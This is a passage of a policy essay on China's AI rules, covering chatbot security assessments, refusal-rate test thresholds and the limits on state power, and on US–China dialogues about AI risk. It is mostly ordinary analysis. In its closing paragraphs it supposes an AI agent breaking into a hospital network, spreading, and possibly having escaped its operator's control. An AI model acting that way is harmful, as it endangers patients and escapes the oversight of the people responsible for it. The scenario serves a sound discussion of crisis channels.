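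These measures continue what Sheehan calls a "vertical and iterative" approach, in which regulators address one application at a time and issue a new rule when an old one proves inadequate. In 2023 he expected the series to lead to a general AI law. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have since drafted versions of one, but a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, published in June 2026, was unsure whether any would become law. The drafts go beyond existing rules in several ways. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' version would let developers train on published works if they paid for them and allowed owners to opt out. It would also protect AI company employees who report safety problems, and require that users be able to revoke an AI agent's authority and shut it down. Scholars' drafts have mattered before. A 2019 draft by a team under the law professor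 Zhang Xinbao resembles parts of the personal information law that China adopted two years later.

### From filing to launch

A company in China that has trained a language model and wants to offer the public a general chatbot needs a security assessment and an entry in the algorithm registry, because such a service can shape public opinion.

The company first tests the model against a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. To test the model's answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000, the model must answer at least 90 percent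 acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. But it cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether, because it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permissible questions, some of which are about China's political system and history.

The company sends the results, along with details of its training data and its list of blocked keywords, to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there question the model themselves before passing the file to Beijing. If the CAC approves, the company can launch, but it must display the registration number, label the model's output and provide a channel for complaints. If the company had built its chatbot on another firm's approved model, it would usually have needed only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

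In *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) called this a licensing requirement and wrote that no other country had one for such services. The requirement hasn't closed the market to Chinese firms. Several major companies opened their chatbots to the public within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, and the CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. Access to foreign models has been more restricted. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, and Apple later removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

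### Control, growth and protection

Sheehan considers information control the overriding purpose of the rules. His best evidence is that China began with recommendation algorithms, an odd place to start if Beijing had mainly wanted to lead the world in AI governance. The 2022 provisions do not even contain the term "artificial intelligence". But he also gives weight to social harms and to China's ambition to lead in AI, and he found little sign that Xi had dictated the details. Many provisions came from scholars and think tanks, which would be hard to explain if censorship were the only aim.

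Zhang argues that the more recent rules mostly help the industry. She says the generative AI measures and various local AI laws offer "little protective value" to the public and instead signal to companies and investors that the government wants growth. She notes that the state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict. A weak economy and American limits on chip exports gave it even less reason in 2023. The changes between the draft and the final text support her argument, as do new clauses encouraging shared computing power and public training data.

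Zhang's claim fits the 2023 measures much better than the 2022 provisions, which gave drivers and consumers rights that cost platforms money. It also doesn't imply that regulation will stay lenient. Zhang argues that regulators were lenient because AI's social harms had not yet threatened stability, and chatbots that encourage emotional dependence may have changed their calculation by 2026.

Daum, who founded China Law Translate, a website that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, explains the continuity between the rules by saying that the CAC applies its existing controls on content and data to each new technology in turn. He finds five concerns in the 2023 draft: censorship, discrimination, intellectual property, misinformation and privacy. He thinks only censorship takes a distinctively Chinese form. He also expects uneven enforcement, because China's speech rules generally target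 content that causes a disturbance. Much forbidden material therefore stays online until it causes trouble, while the threat of punishment makes people cautious. If he is right, the text of a ban is a poor guide to how often officials will use it. Karman Lucero, another researcher at the Yale center, wrote about Chinese AI regulation before any of these rules existed, but no analysis by him of the three rules was found.

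### Whether the rules restrain the state

Another way to judge the rules is by whether they restrain the party-state as well as companies. This test is based on Williams's 2020 paper, in which one of his reasons for distrusting Chinese technology companies was the absence of reliable legal checks on the government. He did not present this argument as a test and has not applied it to these rules. Williams quotes the technology policy specialist Samm Sacks, who found that China's data system lacks "clarity of law, oversight mechanisms and clear pathways for contestation", and those three points can serve as criteria.

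The rules are unclear where politics is involved. A company can measure whether its model refuses 95 percent of a set of questions, but only officials can decide what the "correct political direction" is. Oversight is weak because one agency, the CAC, drafts the rules, receives the filings, judges the assessments and punishes violations. The generative AI measures require officials to keep the trade secrets and personal information they see confidential, but create no independent body to enforce that duty.

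The rules mainly let users challenge companies. A user can ask a platform why its algorithm treated her badly, but the rules give her no right to ask the CAC why a topic vanished from the trending list. Daum says the underlying idea of privacy is that the government protects people's data from companies and other users but keeps access itself. Under real-name registration, for example, other users see only an alias, but the platform keeps a record of the user's identity.

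Officials do face some limits. The CAC must meet the thirty-day deadline and give reasons when it rejects an incomplete filing. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology law at Leiden University, said in China Media Project's *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (2021) that the state could already intervene fairly easily and that the 2021 draft added "a clear and non-negotiable process". A set procedure makes official power more predictable, but it does not in itself let a company refuse.

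Chinese law can also protect individuals when the dispute is not political. ChinaFile describes a recent case in Hangzhou in which a company said AI could do much of an employee's work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he declined. A court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. This is compatible with Williams's view that the lack of judicial independence mattered most in "sensitive cases" that officials could connect to national security.

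By this standard, the rules restrain companies far more than they restrain the state. Sheehan warns against concluding that they are meaningless, since they still change how companies build and test their models. The state's unchecked power may even make safety rules easier to enforce, because a company that cannot refuse an intelligence request cannot easily refuse a safety test either. But if the government itself wants an exception, no Chinese court or regulator is in a position to deny it.

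## Unofficial and official US–China talks on AI risk

No Chinese court can hold the Chinese government to a limit on its own use of AI, so foreign governments that want such a limit have to negotiate for it or apply pressure. The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. By then, experts from the two countries had been meeting unofficially for more than four years. Williams's center at Yale has organized some of the unofficial talks.

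### The Yale center's dialogues

Karman Lucero runs the center's talks on AI. According to CSCC's *AI Governance*, a notice for a University of Pennsylvania event held before the summer of 2025, he leads several Track II dialogues on military and civilian AI with academics, people from companies and other experts from the United States, China and elsewhere. A May 2026 event notice from Yale Center Beijing also mentions Track 1.5 dialogues and lists policymakers among the participants. This may mean that serving officials have begun to attend some of the meetings, or it may only be a change of wording.

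The start date of the AI talks is unconfirmed. Graham Webster, who now edits DigiChina, used to be responsible for the center's US–China Track II dialogues, but his Tech Policy Press biography, *Graham Webster*, doesn't list their subjects.

The Chinese partners are also hard to identify. I-AIIG (2026), an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that Lucero led a delegation there on March 16, 2026. The two sides discussed channels for international dialogue, the role of academics in policy and practical obstacles to scientific exchange. The report describes a single visit and mentions no joint text, so it is unclear whether I-AIIG is a regular partner.

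Leifan Wang, a law professor at Tianjin University, was to study the governance of AI and biosafety at the Yale center in the context of US–China cooperation, according to the CSCC notice. She had earlier worked with Johns Hopkins University experts on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which concern codes of conduct for scientists. It is unclear whether her research on AI and biosafety led to a dialogue.

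There is no evidence that Williams led or attended a dialogue on AI, though as executive director he presumably had some say in what the center organized. His biography on Coursalytics lists technology governance among the subjects of his unofficial dialogues, but not AI.

Robert D. Williams may have been in government by 2024. The Institute for Education (2024), a Washington organization that hosts dinners on AI, published a guest list for a dinner about China that described him as director for China at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign policy. This is the only known source for the appointment. *Multipolar AI?* (2024), the institute's other account of the dinner, gives his name without a title. If the list is right, the job might help explain his silence on China's AI rules, since White House staff rarely publish their own views. The National Security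 Council helped lead the American delegation to the first official talks, held twelve days after the May 2 dinner, but there is no evidence that Williams was part of it.

### How unofficial talks reach governments

The dialogue on AI in national security between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is much better documented. It is separate from the Yale center's talks, although Williams was a fellow at Brookings, and CISS is a different institute from the one Lucero visited. The dialogue began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and says the teams have met in neutral countries.

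In a dialogue of this kind, each host picks a team and the two sides agree on topics. Participants speak off the record and only for themselves. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the whole point is to have candid discussions that governments might be unable to have officially. He was about to leave for a different Track II meeting on AI, in Thailand.

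Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that unofficial talks on advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what one side's systems can do. For instance, an American who explains how a company tests its model for hacking skills might give away which attacks the model is good at.

Ideas from unofficial talks reach governments mainly through the people who take part. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy under President Biden, moderated a public event on Brookings' dialogue (Brookings 2025). Former officials like him know whom to brief, and some go back into government. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the dialogue has also been able to explore new issues before the two governments had fully developed their positions, which is presumably when an outside proposal is easiest to adopt.

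Some dialogues also publish their advice. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a Track II meeting in Beijing on the digital economy, whose agenda included AI and semiconductors. It lists the delegates and the recommendations they agreed on. The Yale center doesn't appear to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a joint statement from any of its AI dialogues, so outsiders can't tell whether they have influenced anyone.

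Influence is hard to prove even for the better documented talks. The Institute for Education reported that guests at the May 2024 dinner credited six years of work by academics and think tanks with laying the foundation for official dialogue. But those guests included the director of Brookings' own China center.

### What the official talks have produced

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks. Four people who attended described the meeting for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a news report. The Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed their worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. The two governments issued separate summaries and no joint document.

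In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Few people would disagree, but the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says this was because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because accepting the statement meant breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. The statement appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting but is not part of a treaty. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI in the early-warning and intelligence systems that inform that decision.

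Official talks on AI then lapsed. In *Interview with Karman Lucero*, published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in October 2025, Lucero said both countries were placing more importance on competition and had too little incentive to work together.

By the following spring, the incentives looked stronger. Just before a Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that AI belonged on the agenda because new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would soon be able to do the same. At the May 2026 summit, the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement on May 19 in answer to a question at a press briefing. The dialogue's scope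 was still unclear, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

After another summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the two governments signed a text on either.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would be much broader than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders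 agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It is also unconfirmed whether the new dialogue has held a first session.

### Williams's case for talking to a rival

Williams does not appear to have written an argument for government talks on AI risk. Readers can construct one from his writing on hacking and international law between 2018 and 2021, although he never applied that reasoning to AI as a whole.

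In his November 2020 chapter for Hass and colleagues, Williams says the United States should openly recognize the interests it shares with China, including a stable global financial system and "not being misled into armed conflict by third-party malefactors". A third party might, for example, stage a cyberattack so that each government blamed the other.

Williams's next premise is that governments can use the same words and mean different things. He made this point about the 2015 cyber pledge in a February 2018 Hoover essay, and in 2020 he extended it to "armed conflict", "critical infrastructure" and "human control" over autonomous systems. This is his most useful premise for AI, because the presidents' statements of 2024 and 2026 both depend on the phrase "human control". If a person approves a computer's recommendation in five seconds, that might count as human control under one government's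 definition but not the other's.

The 2020 chapter supports disrupting hackers at their source, but says Washington must signal clearly so that these operations don't start a larger conflict. It cites an article Williams wrote with Ben Buchanan, a specialist on cyber operations, about the "cybersecurity dilemma", in which one country enters another's networks to protect itself and the other sees this as preparation for an attack.

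Finally, Williams treats talks as an addition to pressure, and in 2020 he suggested easing tariffs in return for progress on intellectual property theft.

These premises support some kind of talks but don't clearly favor the bilateral AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on. In 2018 Williams wanted to use a forum between the two governments. By 2020 he was recommending a United Nations group of government experts on information technology and security. His October 2020 Brookings paper, *International law with Chinese characteristics*, is about Beijing's approach to international rules in general, and it is unconfirmed whether it discusses AI.

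In December 2021, Williams and Moritz Rudolf, a China specialist, published a commentary called *Can Europe Avert a US-China War?* The summary on Project Syndicate describes a European-led effort at de-escalation, modeled on the Helsinki Process of the 1970s, and doesn't mention AI. In that process, 35 countries from both sides of the Cold War signed a non-binding agreement in 1975 that included a promise to notify each other of large military exercises. The precedent is relevant to AI because the two blocs found it useful to warn each other even though they remained enemies.

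Rush Doshi, then a fellow at both Brookings and the Yale center, made the proposal closest to the 2026 incident channel in another chapter of the volume that Hass and colleagues edited. He recommended stronger crisis communication at sea, similar arrangements for space and cyber operations, and eventually an extension to emerging technologies.

### Verification, expertise and China's record

An agreement on AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a model is a file that its owner can copy or hide, and nobody abroad can easily see what a company has trained it to do. Lucero told the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that shared concerns are fairly easy to list but much harder to act on "in a coordinated and credible way". By Williams's account of Chinese companies, verification would be harder still, because Beijing could quietly exempt a developer from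 an agreement.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the talks should aim for a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, rather than an arms-control deal. If neither side promises to give anything up, there is little to verify. This approach suits safety methods that each country would want to adopt anyway. But it would not limit what the two governments build, and the exchange would still carry the risk of leaks that Guest and Zoe Williams describe.

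Another objection is that China sent diplomats to Geneva when the subject needed technical experts. A Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side, and Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the meeting as mainly about US–China relations and secondarily about AI safety. But the same article also lists delegates from the science and industry ministries and from the CAC, which regulates Chinese chatbots. The agencies that would have to carry out an agreement were therefore present, though their delegates may not have been technical experts.

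MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts, citing the stalled Geneva meeting. Xu Yanzi and Sun Chenghao had proposed something similar in China-US Focus in June 2024, arguing that a wider range of participants would bring more perspectives on AI's risks.

Better delegations would probably help with the details, but they wouldn't remove the suspicion behind the Chinese response. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda, which might make the talks calmer but would also exclude the subject the Chinese delegation most wanted to discuss.

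Williams himself did most to document the objection based on China's conduct after the 2015 cyber pledge. His 2020 chapter cites the American complaint that Beijing had broken the pledge, and a government that did so could also break a promise about AI. Doshi, too, blamed China for most of the failure to build crisis channels, although he was cautiously optimistic.

One reply is that talks can work without trust. Brookings says its dialogue has survived because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both governments see that AI could cause an escalation neither wants. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, makes a similar case from the Chinese side. Both replies come from the dialogue's hosts, as Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS.

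The reply is stronger for some agreements than for others. The 2015 pledge required China to give up stolen designs worth a great deal of money, and a promise to hold back a valuable AI capability would require a similar sacrifice. Warning another country about an accident requires a much smaller sacrifice, and the country that gives the warning may also benefit.

Even a warning channel would run into the problem Williams raised in 2018. Suppose an AI agent operated by a private Chinese security contractor breaks into an American hospital network and begins to spread, and American officials use the channel to ask Beijing to stop it. If the contractor was working for the Ministry of State Security, Chinese officials would have to choose between helping and protecting an intelligence operation, and they could truthfully say that the company is private. If the agent had escaped its operator's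 control, they would have good reason to help. American officials might be unable to tell which had happened, but they could still ask Beijing to have the agent shut down before trying to settle who was responsible.
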